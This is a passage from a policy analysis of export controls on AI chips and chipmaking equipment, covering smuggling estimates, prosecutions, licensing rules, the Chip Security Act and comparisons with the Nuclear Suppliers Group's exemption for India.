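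Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the flow from both ends. On the export side, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips a dealer might sell in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. The export-side estimate had a median of about 530,000, and the Chinese-side estimate about 700,000. The final figure combines the two, with more weight on the export side.

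Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling has been discovered. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. No data on chips can narrow that range much. Two of the known cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. Without Megaspeed, which nobody has publicly charged, the total falls from 282,000 to about 171,000.

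Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, had guessed that only hundreds of chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would reach China in 2023 (CNAS 2023). For 2024, it estimated about 140,000, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that model and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI also borrowed part of the CNAS method, so a mistaken assumption about Chinese dealers would affect all three estimates.

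Customs statistics provide a separate check on Epoch AI's total. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' trade records for 2024 and 2025. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and not every server contains restricted chips. But at roughly $31,000 per chip, the price implied by the Supermicro case, the gap would correspond to about 100,000 chips through this one route, which is compatible with that total.

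The median estimate is that smuggling added about 50% to the computing power China bought legally or made itself. That leak is too large to dismiss, but it did not end China's shortage of computing power, whereas one willing manufacturer could have ended Pakistan's shortage of inverters.

### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed investigation

In November 2026 the American government said it had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The largest indictment concerns employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that the employees sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that lacked the space to use them, and that brokers then moved most of them to China. According to the indictment, $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025.

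| Case | Alleged scale | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a front company | Indictment; not yet proved in court |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Criminal investigation; no public charges by 1 December 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer, California | More than $300 million of servers | Owner arrested on 1 October 2026 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 chips | Plea deal |
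| ALX Solutions, California | About 1,600 chips | Two people charged in August 2025 |

In the two California cases, prosecutors say the goods travelled through Singapore and Malaysia. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper proposing a way to authorise chips over mobile networks, notes that investigators had to reconstruct the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later.

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, by November 2025. Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. C4ADS found that the company's layered ownership may lead back to China.

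A joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) shows how slowly the authorities responded. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police jointly inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the case. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no charges or court filings as of 1 December 2026.

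### Why transit countries have little reason to look

Malaysia does not expect China to use AI chips against it, or at least does not say that it does. In the terms of the three-supplier example, it places almost no value on denial. It gains from the data centres and freight, while searching cargo costs money and slows legal trade.

A transit country may also see no legal reason to act. Singapore's government said in early 2025 that it had no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, though it does enforce multilateral ones. No multilateral body has adopted the American rules on AI chips. Customs officers would also struggle to identify front companies, because the evidence is usually in company records abroad. Epoch AI notes that reselling the chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese government does not look for them either.

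The United States therefore has to supply the incentive. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Later that year Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips, and it has since used the rule. Customs officers seized 72 servers, declared as "computer components", at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives their value in Singapore dollars. In October, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported another interception. Together the two shipments were worth about US$25 million, less than 1% of the gap that Juniewicz found in the trade figures for the previous two years. Seizures may deter other smugglers, but at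 this scale they remove little of the supply.

If Malaysia does not police re-exports of chips, the United States can restrict sales to Malaysian data centres, which rely on imported chips. Nobody had this leverage over the Khan network. Its Malaysian supplier made centrifuge parts in its own factory, which only Malaysia could shut down.

### Caps, licences and rented chips

The Biden administration tried this in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. It left the United States and 18 close allies almost free to buy advanced chips, kept arms-embargoed countries such as China shut out, and capped imports by everyone else. For most of these capped countries, the limit was the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years, although approved data-centre operators could exceed it. Megaspeed alone bought well over twice the standard national cap. A cap limits how much can leak through a country,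 however badly that country checks its exports, because smugglers can divert only the chips it imports.

The cap applied to careful and careless governments alike, and India, Poland and Switzerland, among others, resented being in the middle group. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, which it said would stifle innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. During those eighteen months, the United States required no general licence for sending advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore.

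A ban on shipments to China also doesn't stop Chinese companies from using chips elsewhere. From October 2023, sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to firms headquartered in China, wherever those firms took delivery, and BIS issued guidance on such firms' operations abroad in May 2026. But a company that rents computing time never takes delivery of a chip. Renting from a foreign data centre was generally lawful, so Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate. Fortune (2025) recounted a case in which Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models there on Nvidia chips and take the models home.

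BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) explains that the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese customer could rent around 760 of them from one operator before the requirement applied, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. A customer could spread smaller jobs over several unconnected operators, but splitting a large training run that way would be hard.

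The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting requirements. This is a narrower version of the 2025 approach, aimed at places where BIS sees a risk of diversion. It gives those governments a reason to police their ports, since a better record might earn easier access. Days before BIS published the rule, Malaysia said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, predicted that the restrictions would reduce demand for AI computing in the region. Licensing officers still have to work out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers, much as investigators had to with Megaspeed.

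### The Chip Security Act

Congress may go further and require the chips themselves to be traceable. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether advanced chips sent abroad have been diverted. The mechanism could be an inspection, a company's own attestation or a signal from the chip.

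A location signal works by timing how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion can delay a reply from a nearby chip. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it cannot find one that is missing or disconnected.

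The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

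Inspection, the low-technology option, depends on surprise. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require random or short-notice ones. An operator with a month's warning could move chips back into the building for the day. Rehman has no legal training, but this criticism does not require legal expertise, and the Commerce Department could address it when it writes the detailed rules.

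Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that House leaders released an annual defence bill on 8 December 2026 with new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, so a rule that BIS can now withdraw by itself would be harder to undo. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

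### Counting, tracing and inspecting

Export controls on chips assume that somebody can verify how a buyer uses the chips and notice if they move to another country. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls themselves provide no way to do either. Nuclear controls had the same weakness for dual-use parts, but for nuclear material, suppliers could rely on safeguards.

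| Item | Counting | Tracing after sale | Inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | By weight and isotope, to close tolerances | National accounts, seals and cameras | International inspectors, where the country accepts safeguards |
| Inverters | Poor; many makers and ordinary uses | Sales records only | Possible only if inspectors can enter the plant |
| AI chips | Good at the factory; few makers, numbered units | Poor once a buyer resells them | Audits by sellers or American officials, with the host country's consent |
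| Rented computing | Good, from the operator's billing records | Depends on knowing who owns the customer | Review of the operator's records |

Few firms make chips, so they are easier to count than inverters, but they are harder to track than uranium, which emits radiation and leaves particles that inspectors can collect on swabs. Servers look alike, and a pallet of them can be worth millions of dollars. Satellites and power records can reveal a big data centre because it uses so much electricity, but they can't show where its chips came from.

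Renting out chips leaves better records than reselling them. Ansari judges that operators' billing and hardware records could be used now and that identity checks on customers are feasible in the near term. Meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. None of these would cover most chips already sold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends that governments use ordinary means to start tracking existing chips, including resales of H100s.

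Chip inspections can also be less exact than nuclear inspections. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, so its accounts have to be accurate to a few kilograms. If auditors overlook a thousand H100s, that is about 0.15% of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had already delivered.

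## Exceptions made by the leading supplier

Unlike a smuggler, a government can sell restricted goods openly by changing its own rule. If it had persuaded other governments to adopt the same rule, they then have to decide whether to keep it. The United States has put its partners in this position twice, first when it sought nuclear trade with India in 2005 and again when it approved sales of powerful AI chips to China in 2025.

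In the three-supplier example, if each supplier refrains only because it expects the others to, one open sale ends the restraint of all three. But followers that refrain because they fear a penalty still have that reason after the leader starts selling. With a penalty of 7, a follower that joined the leader in selling would gain 4.5 and lose 7, so it would keep refusing orders and the leader would have the market to itself.

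### The exemption for India

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek to supply India with civilian nuclear technology. India had tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998 and would not open its military plants to inspectors. It therefore could not meet the requirement for full-scope safeguards in both American law and the NSG's guidelines.

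Several parties had to agree before trade could begin. India divided its nuclear plants into civilian and military ones, and promised to put 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building under safeguards by 2014. Congress passed a waiver of the American condition in 2006. The IAEA's board approved an inspection agreement in August 2008. That left the NSG, whose 45 members at the time all had to consent.

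According to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the United States first considered asking the group to set criteria for India that other countries outside the treaty could also have tried to meet. Instead, the United States, France and Russia, which all hoped to sell to India, insisted on an exception for India alone.

Small countries led the resistance. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest, and the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland shared many of their objections. They wanted an automatic end to trade if India tested again, a ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology, and regular reviews. A meeting in August ended without agreement. The United States pressed the reluctant governments, and on 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated his country's moratorium on testing. The group agreed the next day.

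The text lets members sell India nuclear and dual-use goods for civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards, without requiring inspection of its other plants. It records India's promises to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, accept more intrusive inspection of its civilian programme, follow the NSG's export rules, and not spread enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries without it. Members must tell one another which sales they approve. Any member can call for consultations, and an Indian test would almost certainly prompt them, but the text specifies no next step. In 2011 the group met one of the hold-outs' demands by reserving enrichment and reprocessing technology for parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a condition that excludes India.

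Supporters of the exemption argued that the old rule had stopped working on India. Three decades of refusals had slowed India's power programme without getting it to give up its weapons, and India, unlike Pakistan's A.Q. Khan, had not passed on weapons technology. The exemption put more reactors under inspection and committed India to the suppliers' export rules. The Bush administration also wanted a stronger India to balance China.

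Critics pointed out that India was short of uranium, so importing fuel for its civilian reactors would let it save more of its own for weapons. Inspectors would have no access to the eight reactors outside the agreement. Critics also said the exemption was unfair to countries that had given up nuclear weapons in return for civilian trade, since India got the trade without giving up its weapons. Both criticisms are sound, but neither is evidence that continued refusal would have changed Indian policy. The United States gained little commercially. A 2010 Indian law exposed equipment makers to claims after an accident, and no American firm built a reactor in India in the next fifteen years.

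### Did the exemption cause China's sales to Pakistan?

China had already sold Pakistan two power reactors, at Chashma, when it joined the NSG in 2004. It told the other members that it would keep supplying those reactors with fuel, and did not mention plans for more reactors. In 2010 it announced two more at the same site. Pakistan does not accept full-scope safeguards, so the guidelines ruled out new sales, but China said an older agreement with Pakistan covered these two. The United States disputed this, and China produced no contract to support its claim. The other members eventually stopped pursuing the matter at meetings, and China went on to build reactors near Karachi as well.

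Critics of the Indian exemption often blame it for these sales, and the order of events partly supports them. During the debate over India, China argued that the group should not discriminate, which many members took as a plea on Pakistan's behalf. China increased its nuclear trade with Pakistan after losing that argument.

But Pakistani officials had said in 2006 that China already planned to sell more reactors and would wait to announce the sales until the US–India agreement was in place. If they were right, China wanted the sales before the exemption existed and expected the exemption to make them easier to defend. The officials spoke a year after the Bush–Singh announcement, so their account cannot show what China would have done if the United States had not pursued the agreement. They also had an interest in making the sales sound settled.

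China did not need the exemption for its legal argument, because Russia had already made the same argument. When Russia planned to sell power reactors to India in the 1990s, it said that a 1988 agreement covered the sale. The United States asked for a copy of the contract, but Russia never provided one, and the sale went ahead.

Russian fuel sales to India give better evidence that the American change of policy weakened the rule. In 2001 Russia shipped fuel to two reactors at Tarapur, relying on the guidelines' exception for exports essential to safety. Nearly all the other members thought this broke the rules, and Russia suspended supply in 2004. The United States then announced that it wanted to sell to India too. When Russia invoked the same exception for the same reactors in 2006, few members objected. The comparison is unusually close because the seller, buyer and goods were the same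 both times, but it shows only that members became more tolerant of sales to India.

The exemption therefore probably made China's sales easier to announce and harder to oppose. But there isn't enough evidence to conclude that it caused the sales, since China had armed and supplied Pakistan for decades, mainly because both countries were rivals of India.

### India's bid to join

The exemption let India buy from NSG members, but it gave India no say over their rules. The group has considered admitting India since 2011. As Reitmann notes, it has no formal membership criteria, so an applicant needs only the approval of every existing member.

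China's conditions became harder to meet over time. By 2015 China was linking India's admission to its own entry into the missile suppliers' body. The United States opposed China's entry because of alleged Chinese missile exports to Pakistan and North Korea. China later insisted that India first join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan would both have to disarm to meet that condition, so many members doubted that China seriously wanted Pakistan in the group.

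Members also worried that India, once admitted, would permanently block Pakistan's admission. In 2016 Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat and former chairman of the group, got India to agree in principle not to do so. The Obama administration lobbied the remaining opponents and may have won over nearly all of them by the end of that year, but it did not persuade China, and India is still outside the group. American pressure had been enough in 2008, when the most stubborn hold-outs were small, friendly countries.

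### The H20, the H200 and Blackwell

The United States needed three years to secure its nuclear exception, which required the consent of 44 other governments. It could make exceptions to its chip controls without consent from anyone else because no multilateral body had adopted those controls.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China in response to the controls. On the performance measure that BIS uses, the H20 scores about 15% as high as the H200. The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Blackwell is the generation after the H200.

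| Date | Chip | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 | Washington requires a licence, and sales stop |
| July 2025 | H20 | The administration promises Nvidia licences |
| August 2025 | H20 | Trump confirms that Nvidia will hand over 15% of its Chinese revenue from the chip |
| December 2025 | H200 | Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy it, but keeps Blackwell off limits |
| January 2026 | H200 | BIS starts to judge applications case by case, and a 25% tariff applies |
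| August 2026 | H200 | China starts to admit deliveries case by case |
| November 2026 | H200 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping |
| December 2026 | Blackwell | House leaders release a bill that would ban sales for 18 months |

The first reversal came after three months, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked it to a deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers could not easily replace. In a similar trade that November, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. The H200 decision also followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the licensing arrangement as negotiated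 between Washington and Beijing.

The payments were also new. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, which made the government's 15% share of H20 revenue legally doubtful. For the H200, the administration avoided this problem by charging a 25% import tariff instead. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so sellers had to bring them into the United States and pay the tariff before sending them on to China. The government earns money from sales that it controls on security grounds. The sums are small by federal standards, since a 25% tariff on the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 would raise at most about $600 million.

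American officials approved far more chips than China let in. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips and the Commerce Department approved 879,000 from Nvidia and AMD, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent was to receive 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, although both are on a Pentagon list of alleged military-backed companies. If most of the approved chips were H200s, their total computing power exceeded Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled up to the end of 2025. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

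Yet in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). China began admitting the chips case by case the next month, but required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and Reuters reported that around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. At $30,000 a chip, Nvidia's sales for the quarter would amount to about 80,000 chips, which is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong figure unless Nvidia had yet to count most of those chips as sold.

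On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. Two days earlier the government had released its rule on remote access to chips in foreign data centres. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had drafted it, which is unusual for a rule that BIS administers.

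### Does selling keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that the United States should keep selling chips to China. Chinese programmers who use Nvidia's chips write for its software and would have to rework their code to switch to Huawei's. If Nvidia leaves, Huawei gains the customers, the revenue and the programmers. In April 2026 Huang called giving up the market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Lutnick had made a similar case for the H20 in 2025, saying the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

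This argument about backfilling is strongest where Huawei can already supply a comparable chip in quantity, because refusing an export then deprives Nvidia of the sale while denying China little.

The main reply is that the buyer also influences how dependent it becomes. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. China's import limits support his claim, because Beijing imposed them while Chinese companies were short of computing power. It made those companies keep most of their H200s abroad, which let them use American chips while leaving the domestic market to Chinese chipmakers.

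Beijing evidently thinks that dependence on Nvidia is a danger, so Huang's argument has some merit. But fostering dependence can work only if the buyer accepts it. The United States would also have to be willing to cut off supply at some point, or the dependence would give it no leverage. When it blocked H20 sales to China in 2025, China was able to retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, and the ban lasted three months.

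### Waivers for Korean and Taiwanese plants

Washington has also made exceptions for its partners' firms. When it restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC already had large plants there. Samsung made more than a third of its storage chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix made around 40% of its working memory in Wuxi. The United States let all three companies keep importing American tools for these plants, at first for a year and later indefinitely.

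These waivers probably helped cooperation because, like the payments to followers in the three-supplier example, they spared South Korea and Taiwan much of the cost of a policy they had not designed.

In August and September 2025 the Trump administration told the companies that their waivers would end on 31 December. It called the waivers a loophole that put American firms at a disadvantage, and said it would license what the existing plants needed to keep running but not expansion or upgrades. South Korea's trade ministry replied that stable operation of the plants mattered to the global supply chain, and TSMC said it was committed to keeping its Nanjing plant running without interruption. At the end of the year the United States gave the three companies approvals for 2026, so production continued. The waivers had been a concession, but the companies now need approval every year, which Washington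 can threaten to withhold.

The change came within weeks of the H20 reversal, so Washington tightened terms for its partners' factories while easing them for an American chip designer. It has also been uneven in controlling high-bandwidth memory. Since December 2024 Samsung and SK Hynix have needed an American licence to sell this memory to China on its own, but every H200 that Nvidia ships there contains it.

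### Have allies relaxed their own controls?

Critics of the H200 sales predict that allies will not keep refusing Chinese orders if the United States accepts them. The prediction is reasonable, and European governments did complain about American exceptions in CoCom during the détente of the 1970s. But there is little evidence that this has happened with chips. South Korea's public objections were about its own firms' plants. No allied government is known to have dropped a control on chips or chipmaking tools because of the H20 or H200 decisions, and some governments have tightened theirs. Malaysia introduced its permit for American AI chips in 2025, and that September the EU adopted an update that added chipmaking equipment to its common control list. Both steps came before the H200 decision, so they don't show how allies responded to it.

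So far, the evidence seems to fit the case in which followers comply because of penalties better than the case in which a single sale ends everyone's restraint. But the record is short, and it would miss some kinds of damage because a government that quietly decides against a new control, or inspects exports less carefully, has no reason to announce it. American pressure on allies to restrict more could also hide any decline in their willingness.

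### Congress and the AI OVERWATCH Act

Members of Congress have tried to limit the president's freedom to make such exceptions. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Nvidia lobbied in 2025, with White House support, to remove one such measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the annual defence bill. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got its successor, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's version of the next defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing called that bill's chip measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Senate Democrats pressed Trump over chip controls when he met Xi again in September (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

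The United States has made exceptions to controls it asked other suppliers to adopt. In 2008 it persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the rule that recipients accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, although India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its 1974 test had prompted the group's creation. China later agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an agreement made before it joined the group in 2004 covered them. Chip controls may face a similar problem. In August 2025, Washington agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Such exceptions may make it harder to persuade allies to forgo sales of their own.

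The bill that House leaders released on 8 December would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The ban would not cover the less advanced H200, so the administration could still license it, but Faisal reports that Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The House was expected to take up the bill that week. The bill would then need approval from the Senate and the signature of the president, whose discretion it would limit.

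The ban on Blackwell would constrain the president more than the 30-day window for congressional review. Congress can also review foreign arms sales, but the president can veto a resolution of disapproval, and Congress has never blocked a sale with one. If the chip reviews follow the same procedure, a president could approve H200 sales even if majorities in both houses objected.

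## Unequal costs among the makers of chip equipment

An export control without exceptions can still cost one supplier far more than another. Five companies, three American, one Dutch and one Japanese, make an estimated 80 to 85% of the world's chipmaking equipment. Their governments all want to keep the most advanced machines out of China but have never adopted the same rule.

A variant of the three-supplier example shows why. Suppose each supplier values denial at 5, denial works only if all three take part, and each has its own customers, so none can take another's orders. Giving up the buyer costs the first supplier 1, the second 3 and the third 7. A joint ban would give the group 15 in security and cost it 11 in profit. But the third supplier would lose 2, so it would refuse even if inspectors could guarantee that the others would comply. The other two would gain 4 and 2, so together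 they could pay the third anything between 2 and 6 and leave all three better off.

The buyer can prevent this bargain by retaliating against the third supplier. If the retaliation costs that supplier 3, it needs at least 5 in compensation, which the others can just afford. If the retaliation costs it more than 4, it needs more than the others would willingly pay.

### Three governments, three sets of rules

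The Netherlands acted first. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Reuters report that in July 2019 the United States persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence for ASML to ship an EUV machine to SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China ever since, but for several years ASML could sell its other models there freely.

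The American rules of October 2022 went much further. They restricted AI chips and required licences to send certain advanced tools anywhere in China, or to send other American items to Chinese plants that made advanced chips. Officials would presume that applications should be denied, according to CSIS's *Seismic Shift*. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to support such plants in any way, even if the machines they worked on were not themselves controlled. One American official told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us", Allen and Goldston report.

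| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Stops EUV machines from going to China |
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts advanced tools, supplies to advanced plants and help from Americans |
| January 2023 | All three | Reach an informal understanding and do not publish its terms |
| July 2023 | Japan | Starts to require licences for a range of advanced tools |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Starts to require licences for ASML's three most advanced immersion DUV models |
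| October 2023 | United States | Controls more tools, and claims control over older ASML immersion models bound for advanced Chinese plants |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Requires its own licences for those older models |
| December 2024 | United States | Blacklists 140 more companies and extends its rules to more foreign-made tools, but exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands |

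These rules only partly overlap. The Dutch and Japanese rules mainly restrict particular machines, regardless of which Chinese company is buying. The United States also restricts particular buyers, through a blacklist called the Entity List, and no ally has done the same for all tools and services. A Chinese chipmaker on that list may therefore be unable to buy an American etching machine but still able to buy a Japanese one. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security told War on the Rocks that Japan and the Netherlands also never barred their citizens from working in advanced Chinese plants. ASML's machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and the company often provides it on site in China.

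The law explains only part of the difference. The Dutch and Japanese governments both controlled items outside the Wassenaar lists in 2023, although CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* claims that they cannot. Allen and Goldston find, more accurately, that allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule, but can generally control some chips and tools that the multilateral bodies have not listed. How far allies go also depends on their willingness and on their capacity to enforce the rules.

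### Stockpiling during the delay

The American announcement gave Chinese chipmakers eleven months' warning before the first new Dutch rule took effect and almost two years' warning before the second, and they used the time to buy equipment. *Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission working paper by Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), reports that China's imports of chipmaking equipment from all countries nearly doubled in December 2023 compared with a year earlier and kept growing strongly in the first half of 2024. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Chinese spending at the five big toolmakers rose by 66% between 2022 and 2024, to $38 billion.

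ASML's sales to China closely follow the timing of the rules. China bought 26% of the immersion DUV machines ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. After the Netherlands restricted the three newest models, Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero, while orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that Chinese firms bought close to 90 immersion machines in 2024. Firms can use these machines to print much finer circuits than a single exposure allows by exposing the same layer of a chip several times, though this costs more and causes more defects.

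Some of these purchases would have happened without the delay, because China was building many plants for older kinds of chip, which its industrial policy had favoured since well before 2022. But executives at the toolmakers also saw stockpiling. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were still struggling to "digest" the machines they had. The CSIS paper takes this to mean that many of the machines were still waiting to be installed.

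A simultaneous announcement would have given China less warning, but it would have taken time to negotiate, and American companies would have kept selling tools to advanced Chinese plants while Washington waited for its allies. The later gap, between the two Dutch rules, probably weakened the controls more, because all three governments had by then agreed on the principle and ASML could still sell older machines under Dutch law that could do much of the same work.

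### What each firm earns in China

| Firm | Main products | Share of revenue from China |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Lithography machines | About 15% before the 2022 rules; 36% in 2024; 27% in 2025; about 20% expected for 2026 |
| Tokyo Electron | Coating, etching, deposition and cleaning tools | 44% in 2024 |
| Applied Materials | Tools for most steps except lithography | 36% in 2024 |
| Lam Research | Etching, deposition and cleaning tools | About 26% in 2023; about 42% in 2024 |
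| KLA | Inspection and measurement tools | Counted in the total below |
| All five | | About 25% in 2022; 39% in 2024 |

The 2024 shares for the first three firms come from Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025), which took them from the committee's report. The figures for Lam are derived from the committee's data on its sales to blacklisted companies. The firms' financial years differ, so "2024" does not cover the same months for all of them.

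For the group as a whole, China became more important after the controls began. Stockpiling partly caused the peak, and China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen. ASML had predicted this fall in October 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025). A year later, it forecast a share of about 20% for 2026, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

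Equipment makers' revenue from China overstates what a stricter rule would cost them. Most of those sales are of tools that no government proposes to ban outright, and other customers may buy what China cannot. Peter Wennink, a former head of ASML, said that if China dropped out, chipmakers would build the plants somewhere else after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". Executives have an interest in reassuring investors, but recent demand supports his claim. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that in October 2026 ASML announced record quarterly sales of €11.7 billion and warned that it could not keep up with orders for AI. But chipmakers elsewhere mostly want EUV machines for their most advanced chips and may not need all the immersion machines that China would have bought.

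### Did foreign toolmakers take American sales?

American toolmakers have long complained that they lose Chinese customers to foreign competitors when the United States imposes controls alone. Bonnet and colleagues offer the most systematic test of this backfilling. They used monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024 for seven exporters, including the United States, the EU and Japan. They compared exports to China of products under new American controls with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports of uncontrolled chip-related products to China. These comparisons help separate the effect of the controls from swings in world demand and general trends in trade with China.

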